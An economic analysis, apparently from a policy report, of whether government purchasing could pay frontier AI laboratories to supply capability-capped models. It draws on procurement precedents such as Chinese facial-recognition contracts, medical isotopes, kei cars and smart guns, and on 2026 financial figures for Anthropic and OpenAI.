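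The scientists who did respond tended to be those already close to the topic. A summary by the American Economic Association shows that this closeness affected who applied much more than the amount of money did. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a call for capped AI to draw researchers away from the frontier laboratories. Specialists in medical records would come forward first for the coding contract because it is close to their existing work. Researchers who train the largest general models would need much more persuading.

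An AI company can reassign its employees, which the NIH can't do with university scientists. But employees who dislike their new work can leave for a competitor that is still working on frontier models. Building a coding model distilled from the company's main one might change their work so little that nobody would mind. The contract would then cost little to fill, but it would move hardly anyone away from frontier research.

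### What a public buyer can set off

The US Air Force has used two methods to choose projects in a programme for small companies. Under the older, "specified" method, officials named the technology they wanted. Under the newer, "open" method, companies could suggest anything that might be useful. *Opening Up Military Innovation*, by Howell, Rathje, Van Reenen and Wong, compared companies that narrowly won awards with companies that narrowly missed them. Winning an open award made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to win later defence contracts outside the programme. Winning a specified award had no measurable effect on either, but made the company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

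An official who wants a lively technology industry would prefer the open version, but a buyer of capped AI has reason to prefer the specified one, because the supplier does what the buyer asked and changes little else. A contract that sets a precise task and a capability ceiling would be the specified kind. It might also attract companies that depend on government awards and would never have built a frontier model.

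### Facial recognition in China

The closest evidence on what happens when a government buys AI comes from China, where police forces hire companies to recognise faces in street-camera video and give them access to the video for the work. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman studied whether this work helped or hindered the companies' products for private customers in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022).

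Building a police system could either hinder or help a company's work on software for shops. The company can't use some resources, such as engineers, on both at once, but it can reuse data and trained algorithms. An algorithm that has learned to follow a suspect between cameras can also follow a shopper between shelves. Which effect is larger depends on how scarce the engineers are and how much the data helps.

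The economists identified 7,837 Chinese companies that work on facial recognition and searched nearly 3 million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They found that 1,095 of the companies had at least one contract. Chinese companies must register new software with a ministry, so the economists could also count each company's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by whether they were for government, for commercial customers or for a user who was unclear.

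Beraja and colleagues compared companies whose first police contracts came from different places, rather than companies with and without contracts, because stronger companies win more contracts. They called a contract data-rich if the local authorities had bought more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median area had, and data-scarce if they had bought fewer. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the contract. The other benefits of a police contract, such as money, reputation and useful contacts, should affect both groups alike, so any difference between the groups should come from the extra data.

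The table gives the estimated change in the number of software products three years after a company's first police contract.

| | Commercial software | Government software |
|---|---|---|
| Change after a data-scarce contract | +5.8 | +5.6 |
| Further change if the contract was data-rich | +1.9 | +2.9 |
| Total change after a data-rich contract | +7.7 | +8.5 |

The further increase was 20 percent for commercial software and 52 percent for government software, relative to the level before the contract. Companies were therefore writing more software for the police and for private customers at the same time. Any shortage of engineers was too mild to outweigh the benefits of the contract.

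The case that data caused the difference is fairly strong. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before their contracts. The result also held when the economists allowed for the contract's value, the area's wealth and the tasks the police had set. It held without Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections matter most, and without contracts from a company's home province. To test whether a contract merely advertises a company's quality, they looked at subsidiaries that had less need to prove their quality because their parent company already had a contract. Data-rich contracts still led to more commercial software.

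Companies also produced more software for storing and managing data after a data-rich contract, so they seem to have learned to handle large datasets. But this learning explained little of the commercial growth. When the economists controlled for how much a company stood to gain from such skills, the estimate hardly changed, which suggests that the data and the algorithms trained on it mattered directly.

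The count of products has weaknesses. A trivial program counts as much as an important one, although the result also held for major releases alone. The neural network identified the intended customer correctly only 72 percent of the time. A count of finished software also doesn't measure how engineers spent their time, so a company might have dropped long-term research that would never have appeared in the register.

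For steering, the mix of products matters as much as the number. Companies that won data-rich police contracts had released an average of 10.0 government products and 10.1 commercial ones before their first police contract. Adding the estimated changes gives 18.5 and 17.8, so the government share rises only from about 50 percent to 51. This rough calculation suggests that the police contracts changed how much these companies produced far more than what kind of customer they served.

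Beraja and colleagues point out that giving data to some firms could discourage new ones from entering the industry. An earlier version of their paper, *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (2021), includes a model of the whole economy in which government demand for AI can speed up growth but also distort the direction of innovation and draw resources away from other uses. A comparison of contract winners can't detect any such displacement between firms or industries. The same three economists, writing with Andrew Kao, argue in the paper summarised in The Living Library's *AI-tocracy* that an authoritarian government's demand for facial recognition also stimulates uses beyond its own. Unrest in a Chinese locality led the authorities there to buy more of the technology, so the demand came from politics rather than progress in AI.

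The companies in the study moved between customers for the same technology. A laboratory with a contract for capped AI would move between a weaker product and a stronger one, and the inputs it could share might be different. In the economists' model, government data adds little if a company can get a good substitute privately. Chinese companies couldn't, because the police held most of the useful video, whereas frontier laboratories already have enormous amounts of general data.

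Hospital records coded by experts are probably more like the police video than like ordinary web pages, since they are private and expensive to produce. Beraja and colleagues name health as another field where governments hold most of the data. If the ministry gave its records to a frontier laboratory, they might still improve the laboratory's next general model even if the laboratory were banned from reusing them. The economists note that a company that can't share the data may still be able to share an algorithm trained on it.

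The ministry could withhold its records, making the contract more like a data-scarce one. That should reduce the spillover, but companies with data-scarce contracts also later released nearly six more commercial products each. Some of them may have already been expanding when they won their first contract. The rest of the increase could have come from the money, experience or reputation that a government customer brings, and a supplier of capped AI would get those even without access to the records.

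## Have buyers ever paid makers to offer less?

Chinese police forces wanted the best facial recognition they could get, just as donors wanted effective vaccines and prize sponsors wanted better machines. A buyer of capped AI would instead pay the supplier to accept a limit. Governments have occasionally tried this with other products. They have paid extra for medical isotopes made without bomb material, bought office equipment that uses little power when idle, cut taxes on cars with small engines, and offered to favour makers of guns that only the owner can fire.

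### Medical isotopes without bomb material

Doctors use technetium-99m, a short-lived radioactive tracer, to take images of hearts and bones. It comes from molybdenum-99, which most suppliers make by putting small plates of uranium, called targets, into a research reactor. For decades most targets contained highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. The reactor consumes at most 3 percent of it, so the waste is dangerous too. Low-enriched uranium also works and is too dilute for a bomb.

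Patients get the same tracer either way, but the safer method costs more. According to the National Academies' *Molybdenum-99 for Medical Imaging* (2016), a low-enriched target of the old design would yield only about a fifth as much molybdenum as a highly enriched one. IRE in Belgium and Mallinckrodt in the Netherlands redesigned their targets and raised this to about 80 percent, but they would still need a quarter more targets for the same output. One supplier said conversion was costing each company $25 million to $40 million, a figure the Academies could not check.

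In January 2013, Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began paying hospitals an extra $10 for each outpatient dose from the safer source. Patients owe $2 of that, according to MedLearn, which advises hospitals on billing.

The payment had little visible effect on demand. In 2016 the National Academies reported that suppliers worldwide could make more molybdenum from low-enriched targets than customers wanted. The safer version had no added benefit for patients, and the old version was easy to get. NTP, the South African supplier, used low-enriched targets in about half of its production runs in 2015 and said it could switch fully in about eight days if demand justified it. NTP and the Australian supplier ANSTO had higher costs than their competitors but couldn't charge much more, which they called "unsustainable". In *Another drug shortage. Another price hike*,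 the hospital purchasing group Vizient dismisses the $10 as a "token payment" that doesn't cover the extra cost. Vizient's members would gain from a larger payment.

Meanwhile, Congress had passed the American Medical Isotopes Production Act of 2012, which banned exports of highly enriched uranium for isotope production after seven years, with a possible delay of up to six more if safer supplies ran short. Three of the five main suppliers depended on American uranium. The National Academies judged that the ban gave them a strong incentive to convert and that the Act was speeding up conversion. The US government also shared the cost, giving $9.4 million to IRE, $4.6 million to Mallinckrodt and $24.3 million to NTP and South Africa's state nuclear company.

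But the change began before the Act and the Medicare payment. NTP began developing low-enriched targets in 2007 and was selling molybdenum from them by 2011, even though it used South African uranium and so wasn't affected by the American ban. IRE and Mallinckrodt began in 2010. Governments had been trying for years to get bomb material out of civilian use, and suppliers could probably see that restrictions were coming. The Act then gave them a deadline for completing the change, and the subsidies helped pay for it.

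The conversion still took longer than planned. The US government postponed the export ban in 2020 because there wasn't enough of the safer product, and brought it into force in January 2022. IRE planned to convert fully by the end of 2019 but finished in 2023. Medicare stopped the $10 payment after 2025. According to ASNC's *CMS finalizes hospital outpatient payments for 2026*, the replacement, also $10 a dose, requires at least half of the molybdenum to come from the United States. Medicare's reason, according to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, was that foreign subsidies kept prices too low for American producers to invest.

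The large suppliers that converted did stop making the old product, as a buyer of capped AI would want, but they were converting production lines they already had. IRE and Mallinckrodt each had two sets of shielded processing rooms and planned to convert one while the other kept supplying hospitals. Once both sets had been converted, neither company had a line left for the old method. An AI laboratory, by contrast, can start selling a capped model without shutting anything down.

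### One watt when idle

President George W. Bush called the many devices that draw power while switched off "vampire devices", according to Government Executive's *Bush orders agencies to buy energy-efficient products* (2001). In July 2001 he signed *Executive Order 13221*, which required federal agencies to buy products that use no more than one watt on standby, or the lowest available if none met that limit. Agencies could ignore the rule if a product would cost more over its lifetime or work less well, so they did not have to accept worse performance.

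Makers could typically comply for no more than a dollar per device, against about $10 in electricity savings over six years, according to Harris, Bartholomew and colleagues in *Using Government Purchasing Power to Reduce Equipment Standby Power*. The usual fix, a more efficient power supply, was also smaller and lighter and could work on different countries' voltages.

The federal government was a fairly small customer. Harris and colleagues assumed it bought about 5 percent of the office equipment sold in the United States, 2 percent of large appliances and video equipment, and 0.5 percent of other consumer electronics. Even so, Dell committed to getting its mainstream desktop computers below one watt for customers everywhere. In January 2002 the government's public list had 80 products from 6 makers, and a year later it had nearly 1,500 from 27. Some of that growth must have come from makers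 reporting products they already sold.

Officials also avoided asking for much more than makers could already do. They generally wanted agencies to have a choice of at least three suppliers. *Evolution of Energy Efficiency Programs Over Time* (Payne, Cheung and Fisher, 2014) reports that officials relaxed the limit for some products because too few models met it. For example, they at first allowed desktop computers three watts.

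Standby power fell sharply across the wider market. New televisions used an average of more than 4 watts on standby in 2000 and well under 1 watt by 2011, according to *Benchmarking of the standby power performance of domestic appliances* (2012), a study for IEA 4E, an intergovernmental programme on efficient appliances. The figures cover Australia, New Zealand, South Korea, India, the United States, Canada and 13 EU countries. The study attributes most of the fall to regulation and to early warning of it. South Korea announced in 2005 the targets that some products would have to meet by 2010, and it had consistently low standby power.

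The American order's contribution is hard to measure. Harris and colleagues forecast that after five years it would save agencies about 230 gigawatt-hours a year and the whole country nearly 4,000. But the larger figure assumes that the share of the wider market following the government's lead would rise to 50 percent. This is hard to check because the programme later stopped collecting data on products without the government's Energy Star efficiency label, as Payne and colleagues point out. The programme also had no budget for enforcing the order, even after Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2007.

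Reducing each device's standby power didn't necessarily reduce total standby use. In *Should the next standby power target be 0-watt?*, Meier and Siderius describe a huge increase in the number of devices that always draw power, and suggest that standby probably takes a larger share of electricity than it did 20 years earlier. Similarly, capping individual AI models doesn't limit the total amount of frontier work.

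### Japan's small cars

Japan has had a class of "kei", or light, cars since 1949. JST, the country's science and technology agency, gives the current limits as an engine of 660 cubic centimetres and a body 3.4 metres long, 1.48 metres wide and 2 metres high. Makers also keep to a limit of 63 horsepower (64 metric horsepower). In return, owners pay 10,800 yen a year in car tax, compared with 39,500 yen for an ordinary two-litre car in JST's example, a saving of about $265 at the exchange rate JST used. They also pay less for insurance and weight tax.

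Unlike a computer with low standby power, a kei car is worse in ways its driver notices. It has less room and accelerates slowly on a motorway. But it is cheap to run and easy to park, and kei cars make up more than a third of new cars sold in Japan.

Makers design right up to the limits. A typical kei car has a 658 cc engine and is 3.395 metres long. Some kei cars may have exceeded the limits. The motoring writer Simanaitis (2014) recalls that Mitsubishi reported 64 horsepower for its very quick Dangan ZZ of 1990 "with an automaker wink", and that nobody challenged the figure. Ito and Sallee (2014) found related behaviour under Japan's fuel-economy rules, which set easier targets for heavier cars. Many new models weighed just enough to qualify for an easier target, which suggests that makers were adding weight to get it. Nvidia likewise designed AI chips for China to fall just below American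 export limits.

The ceiling has also risen. The government raised the engine limit from 360 cc to 550 cc in 1976 and then to the current 660 cc in 1990, an increase of 83 percent in all. Makers and drivers both had reasons to welcome each change. Suppliers of capped AI and the hospitals using it would have similar reasons to ask for a higher ceiling, especially as frontier models improved and the capped ones looked increasingly dated.

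There is some sign that kei cars drew carmakers' attention away from larger ones. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Japan's kei class*, the Japanese government worried that they distracted carmakers from models they could export. A buyer of capped AI would want this effect, but the evidence is an official's concern, not a measurement. Japanese companies remained among the world's biggest exporters of larger cars throughout. Suzuki and Daihatsu specialised in small cars, while Toyota sold kei cars built by its subsidiary Daihatsu and kept developing its other cars.

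The kei market shows that an industry can sustain itself on a limited product for decades, but also that the support may have to last as long. When the tax break was criticized in 2012, more than 60 years after the class began, carmakers said that ending it would mean the end of kei cars (*Demise Of Kei Cars Predicted*, The Truth About Cars, 2012). They had an obvious interest in saying so, but without the tax break Japanese drivers would have had less reason to choose a 660 cc engine.

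### Guns that only the owner can fire

A smart gun unlocks only when it recognises an authorised user, for example by a fingerprint or a radio signal from a ring or watch. This could stop a child or a thief from firing it. But it might fail to recognise its owner in an emergency, and reliability matters most to police officers and people who keep a gun for self-defence.

In 2000, Smith & Wesson, then one of the largest American gunmakers, signed an agreement with the Clinton administration and several cities that were suing the industry. The company promised to spend 2 percent of its gun revenue on smart-gun technology and to include the technology in all new models within three years. Local governments formed a coalition that would favour companies accepting these terms when it bought guns for the police. The preference depended on how a company designed and sold guns for all its customers,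 so it resembled an AI contract that limits what the seller does outside the contract.

No other major gunmaker signed. Gun owners boycotted Smith & Wesson, and its sales fell sharply. Its British parent company, which had bought it for about $112 million in 1987, sold it for $15 million in 2001. The new owners never kept the smart-gun promise. Extra police orders could not make up for the loss of private customers.

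A 2002 New Jersey law made the problem worse. It required the state's dealers to sell only smart handguns starting three years after anyone in the United States first sold a smart gun. Gun-rights supporters therefore had a reason to keep the first model off the market. Shops in California and Maryland planned to sell a German smart pistol in 2014 but backed down after protests and, in Maryland, death threats. In 2019, New Jersey replaced the law with a requirement that dealers stock at least one approved smart gun.

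The Obama administration tried again in 2016 by publishing specifications for a smart pistol that police forces might buy. The country's largest police organisation objected to officers being used as guinea pigs, and no large order followed. The specifications alone gave gunmakers little reason to invest, because each would have had to pay for the research and risk a boycott before receiving an order.

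Biofire, a start-up in Colorado, eventually began taking orders in 2023 for a pistol that recognises fingerprints and faces, at about $1,500. Its founder had received an early grant from a $1 million smart-gun challenge funded by technology investors. The established gunmakers kept making ordinary guns, much as the big carmakers kept making ordinary cars during the contest for efficient ones.

### Which of these is most like AI?

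| Case | Cost of the limit to the user | Size of the buyer | Legal limit behind the purchase | Work on the unrestricted product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical isotopes | Same scan, higher price | Medicare is large, but paid only $10 a dose | US export ban on bomb material | Main suppliers that converted ended it |
| Standby power | None, and lower electricity bills | About 0.5 to 5 percent of US sales | None in the US at first; regulation in other countries | Largely disappeared |
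| Kei cars | Less power and space | Millions of drivers, with a tax break | Limits define the tax class, but larger cars remain legal | No clear fall |
| Smart guns | Higher price, possible failure to fire | Police forces, few of which committed to buy | New Jersey's law, which never took effect | No sign of a fall |

In two of the four cases, the unrestricted product faded from the market. Users in both lost almost nothing by giving it up, and governments used or threatened regulation. Where the limit reduced something customers valued, as with cars and guns, makers kept selling the unrestricted version. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of regulation from that of the small loss to users, but a buyer of capped AI would usually have neither regulation to support it nor a limit that takes so little away from users.

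Of these cases, standby power is the least like AI, because a television with a one-watt standby mode still shows the same picture. The closest AI equivalent would be a limit on abilities the customer never uses, such as virology skills in a medical coding model. But the supplier could leave those skills in its other models, whereas Dell found it worthwhile to change its main line of computers for everyone.

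Much of the danger from both isotopes and frontier AI arises during production. A correctly coded medical record is equally useful whether or not its supplier also trains frontier models, so a health ministry could pay extra for records from suppliers that don't. Hospitals would have no more reason to choose those suppliers than they had to choose the safer technetium. The ministry would also lack the power the United States had over isotope makers, three of which needed American uranium to use the old method.

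Kei cars are the best match for a general capability ceiling, since the limit reduces performance that drivers would otherwise pay for. Their history suggests that steady support could keep a capped AI industry alive while frontier research continued undiminished. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a stronger AI model can help its developer build a still stronger one, whereas a larger engine doesn't help a carmaker design the next.

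Smart guns are the closest parallel to AI in how accepting a limit could affect sales to other customers. A laboratory that limited all its models would risk losing customers who wanted the strongest one. These might include a big public buyer, since the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models in their 2026 dispute. Like Smith & Wesson, the laboratory would have to weigh the new orders against the sales it might lose.

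## How large would a buyer have to be to matter to a frontier laboratory?

Smith & Wesson accepted limits on its guns, and police orders could not replace the private customers it lost. A frontier laboratory would weigh a contract for deliberately limited AI against sales of tens of billions of dollars a year and the much larger profits its investors expect later.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI earn

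In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company publishes before selling shares to the American public. It took in $16.28 billion in the first half of the year, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About 80 percent came from businesses that pay for what they use. Running models for customers cost $2.4 billion.

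Anthropic's official accounts show an $80 billion loss for those six months, mostly from changes in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports an operating profit of $1.62 billion when those changes and other non-cash items are left out. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, more than in the whole first half.

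OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter, nearly 50 percent more than in the second, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two firms have counted revenue differently, so the comparison is rough. OpenAI still spends far more than it earns, with an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the quarter according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). Its growth may also have stalled. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its sales pace had not changed in two months and that its quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below its own projections.

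At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in about eight days, which equals the size of the ten-year pneumococcal vaccine fund. The $200 million that the health ministry might promise for medical coding equals a little more than one day of sales.

### Bills that fall due whether or not customers stay

A guaranteed purchase could matter more to a laboratory than its size suggests, because the laboratory has promised to buy far more compute than its customers have promised to pay for. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counts at least $542 billion in future commitments by Anthropic. Other counts run as high as about $800 billion, depending on which leases and equipment they include. Tully counts $630 billion, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent, or about $441 billion.

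Most customers can cut their use or leave at short notice. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. A buyer who guaranteed $20 billion over five years would have nearly tripled that figure, while adding only $4 billion a year to sales.

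Such a buyer could probably get a good price and close attention from senior managers. It would have most influence in a slump, when the laboratory had idle chips and needed revenue. But an order for a capped model that runs on idle chips takes no computing power away from frontier research, and the revenue may even help the laboratory keep funding that research.

### What would it cost to move some of the chips?

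*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's S-1, which describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company can assign the same chips to research, model development, customers or its own internal work. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates from the accounts that paying customers made up at most 27 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent therefore went to everything else, up from at least 62 percent in 2025. That remainder includes free users as well as research, so the research share could be much lower.

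The S-1 also says that demand for compute has historically exceeded Anthropic's supply. In the short run, the company is therefore close to the small model's fixed-compute case, where a new contract has to displace another use of compute, though this could be work for other customers instead of research. Over a year or more, Anthropic can buy more chips, and its compute spending rose fourfold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

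Gan also infers from the shortage that if customers would have bought more and Anthropic still kept the chips for research, it must have valued them more highly there. This gives a rough idea of the price a buyer would have to beat. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 for each dollar it spent running models for customers ($16.28 billion divided by $2.4 billion).

Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter, an annual rate of $22.4 billion. If 73 percent of that went to uses other than serving paying customers, those uses cost about $16.4 billion a year. Moving a tenth of that compute, worth $1.6 billion, would cost more than $11 billion a year at $6.80 per dollar of compute moved. The true price could be lower, because the next customers might have paid less than the average, or higher, because Gan's reasoning gives only a minimum.

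This money would buy little delay. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used, so cutting research compute by a tenth would slow research by about 5 percent. If compute keeps quadrupling every year, the laboratory's supply of research compute would permanently be just under a month behind where it would otherwise have been, which is less than the six-week postponement Anthropic chose for itself.

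### Why investors care so little about present sales

A laboratory's chances of leading the field in ten years matter far more to its investors than what it sells today. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, works backwards from the prices investors have paid for shares to the sales that could justify them. Andrew Peterson, who teaches at the University of Poitiers, treats the price as the value today of all the cash the business will ever produce:

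Price = the sum, for years t = 1 to 10, of R<sub>t</sub>m<sub>t</sub> / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup>, plus R<sub>10</sub>m<sub>10</sub>(1 + g) / [(r − g)(1 + r)<sup>10</sup>]

R<sub>t</sub> is revenue in year t, and m<sub>t</sub> is the share of it left as cash after all costs, including taxes and new investment. The discount rate r reflects how much less investors value money that is distant and uncertain. The last term covers all years after the tenth, with yearly growth g.

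In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, when its annual sales rate was just over $47 billion. Peterson assumes that revenue grows by the same percentage every year for ten years, while the cash margin rises steadily from −10 percent to 25 percent. He also assumes a discount rate (r) of 15 percent and growth (g) of 2 percent a year after that. To justify the valuation, revenue must then grow by 41 percent a year, reaching $1,469 billion in year ten.

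At a 25 percent margin, that year produces $367 billion of cash. The following year's cash, growing by 2 percent a year for ever, is worth 367 × 1.02 / 0.13, or about $2,880 billion, as of year ten. Ten years of discounting at 15 percent divides this by 4.05 and leaves about $712 billion. Doing the same for the earlier years gives the rest of the price:

| When the cash arrives | Value today | Share of the price |
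|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | about $9 billion | 1 percent |
| Years 6 to 10 | about $244 billion | 25 percent |
| After year 10 | about $712 billion | 74 percent |

On these assumptions, the first five years of business are worth almost nothing to an investor except as a way to reach the later years. Peterson also found that doubling starting sales lowers the revenue required in year ten by only 2 or 3 percent. So a contract for capped AI that doubled Anthropic's sales would hardly reduce the need for enormous growth.

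The $1,469 billion figure depends heavily on the assumptions. With a discount rate of 10 percent and a final margin of 40 percent, Anthropic would need only $386 billion of revenue in year ten. Peterson doesn't claim investors made this calculation. The price of a share with special protections can also overstate what a company is worth, and investors may expect other income, such as royalties on drugs that AI helps discover.

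If a buyer built up a capped AI industry as big as the consulting firm Accenture, it would still produce far less cash than investors hope for from the frontier. Accenture, an ordinary service business, had $69.7 billion of revenue in its 2025 financial year and produced $10.9 billion of cash, about 3 percent of what Anthropic would need in year ten.

### What would rival the value of leading?

In November 2026 Anthropic set a price range for its shares that valued it at up to $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). Suppose a contract required the company to fall behind its rivals, and this lowered its value by 10 percent. At the top of the range, shareholders would need profit with a present value of $140 billion to be no worse off. Over ten years at a 15 percent discount rate, that comes to about $28 billion a year. If the company kept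 a quarter of each dollar the buyer paid, the buyer would have to order about $112 billion of capped AI every year.

| Fall in company value | Profit needed each year for ten years | Purchases needed each year at a 25 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent ($14 billion) | $2.8 billion | $11 billion |
| 10 percent ($140 billion) | $28 billion | $112 billion |
| 50 percent ($700 billion) | $139 billion | $558 billion |

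Nobody knows which row is right. A short delay might cost a laboratory almost nothing, but losing the lead permanently might cost it most of its value. The table also uses a discount rate meant for a risky business. A government's promise is much safer, which justifies a lower rate. At 5 percent, the middle row falls to about $18 billion of profit and $73 billion of purchases a year. If share prices dropped by half, every figure would halve.

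The last two columns differ because most of what a customer pays goes toward delivering the product. Paying directly for restraint would cost $28 billion a year, while software orders would have to reach $112 billion a year to produce the same profit. The larger sum would also buy a lot of software, though hospitals, schools and offices would have to find a use for it.

A buyer might do better to sign up all the leading laboratories at once, so that each roughly keeps its position relative to the others. Each firm could then lose much less, but the buyer would have to pay several of them, and OpenAI alone was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

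Anthropic's leaders have to consider more than money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its seven co-founders will together control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. People with that much control could accept less money than shareholders would want if they thought a slower pace was safer, or refuse any sum if they thought the world was safer with Anthropic in the lead.

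### Which buyers have that kind of money?

The US government is an obvious candidate. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* puts federal agencies' commitments to AI contracts at $7.2 billion in 2026. IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, which draws on the same research, puts them at $675 million in 2024. The contracts could be worth up to $91.8 billion if agencies used them in full. These figures aren't yearly budgets, because the data in Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026) cover contracts from September 2023 to March 2026. The money also goes to many kinds of suppliers, not just frontier laboratories.

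| Fund or buyer | Amount | Days of Anthropic's third-quarter sales |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine fund | $1.5 billion | 8 |
| British public AI contracts, 2025 | about $1.5 billion | 8 |
| Frontier carbon removal fund | $1.8 billion | 10 |
| US federal AI contracts, money committed | $7.2 billion | 39 |
| US federal AI contracts, maximum value | $91.8 billion | 503 |

Only the last row is large enough to compete with the sums in the previous table, and only for about a year. The Defense Department accounts for roughly $90 billion of that amount. A military buyer worried about foreign rivals has little reason to ask for a weaker model, so most of the public money that might steer a laboratory is controlled by an agency likely to steer it toward the frontier.

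Poorer countries could pool their orders, as Gavi does for vaccines, and the Center for Global Development's planned purchasing tools would make a joint specification easier to write. But the countries would still have to find the money. If a pool spent as much every year as the pneumococcal fund spent in total, its spending would equal about 2 percent of Anthropic's yearly sales at the third-quarter rate. A frontier laboratory could ignore a buyer of that size, but the pool might matter a great deal to a small firm making health tools in local languages, which could become a good supplier of capped systems.

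Large companies already provide most of Anthropic's revenue. Tully reports that 11,900 of them each spend more than $100,000 a year. Redirecting a tenth of the compute Anthropic doesn't use to serve customers might take $11 billion a year, so a thousand companies would have to pledge $11 million each. Companies have pooled money this way for carbon removal, but buying carbon removal does not make them less competitive. A bank that promised to use only capped models would worry that its rivals were using more capable ones.

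The biggest cloud companies could slow a laboratory by supplying it with less compute, which no ordinary customer can do. Forlini points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. But these companies gain when a laboratory grows, and they have frontier ambitions of their own.

### The Pentagon tries to change a supplier's terms

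A dispute in 2026 tested how far a powerful customer could push a frontier laboratory. Anthropic had signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the year before. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

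In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to drop the exceptions, and Amodei refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had used for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The label could stop military contractors from using Anthropic's models in their defence work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement respected similar limits, though the company accepted the Pentagon's wording about lawful use. The State and Treasury departments also moved away from Anthropic.

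Anthropic sued in March, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge. Neither ruling settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

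Anthropic kept both exceptions, and its business still grew. According to company figures collected by Peterson, its annualized sales rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, when it also raised $65 billion from investors. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, and the California ruling probably limited the damage. Even at February's rate, the whole Pentagon contract was worth only about five days of sales. Losing it was far less serious than the threat to Anthropic's other customers, which only a government could have made.

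The Pentagon could not make Anthropic change course, even by threatening the company's wider business, but it got a supplier on terms it could accept because a competitor was ready to take the work. A health ministry could likewise find another firm to build a capped coding model, but that wouldn't slow the firm that declined.

The dispute is an imperfect test because the Pentagon wanted fewer limits and Anthropic refused on principle. A buyer asking for more limits might appeal to the same principles, but would still have to overcome the commercial reasons for staying ahead, which in February favored giving in to the Pentagon.

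### Customers who already choose weaker models

Many customers don't pay for the strongest model available. Vercel, a company that runs software for other developers, reported in July 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had reached 29 percent of the AI traffic on its platform. The best of these models are some months behind the frontier. Peterson cites other Vercel figures showing that the volume of text processed by OpenAI's models nearly doubled from June to July, while the value of that text at published prices rose by only about 15 percent. The average price must have fallen by roughly 40 percent, because OpenAI cut prices, customers switched to cheaper models, or both.

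Businesses also save money by routing easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Medical coding could work this way, with a small model coding routine visits and a stronger one coding complicated surgery. Vercel's customers are software developers who can change models easily, so hospitals may be slower to follow.

This is encouraging for a buyer of capped AI, because it shows that a weaker model can win customers if it is cheap and good enough for the task. Customers also appear to compare prices closely. Demirer and colleagues, whose 2025 estimates Gan uses, found a short-run price elasticity just above one, so when prices fall, use rises enough to leave total spending almost unchanged.

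Yet these customers presumably choose weaker models only to save money. As frontier firms cut prices, former frontier models become cheap, and a fixed ceiling would exclude them. Volume also exaggerates how much business has moved, since cheap models can process a lot of text for little money. Demand for cheaper AI has not deprived the frontier firms of business, either. The Straits Times attributes OpenAI's recovery in the same quarter to price cuts, along with better models and agents.

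### The use that no customer pays for

A frontier laboratory is one of the most important users of its own models. Its strongest model can write code for experiments, run them, check the results and suggest what to try next, which helps the laboratory build a successor that does the same work better. This internal use involves no sale, so outside buyers have no order they could cancel to discourage it.

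This use is central to both companies' plans. Mowshowitz reads the S-1's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning having AI improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Peterson reports that OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a stated business goal. If either company succeeds, the income from selling a model could be small compared with the value of using it to build the next one before its rivals do.

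Gan's model gives an idea of how large that value might be. It assumes that, with the same compute, the most advanced AI model in the scenario does research ten times as fast as the first. Because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, a laboratory still using the first AI model would need a hundred times as many chips to keep up. The tenfold figure comes from a forecast scenario, not a measurement. Even if the true speed-up were only threefold, it would be worth nine times the chips, far more than a buyer could offset by renting a tenth of the laboratory's chips.

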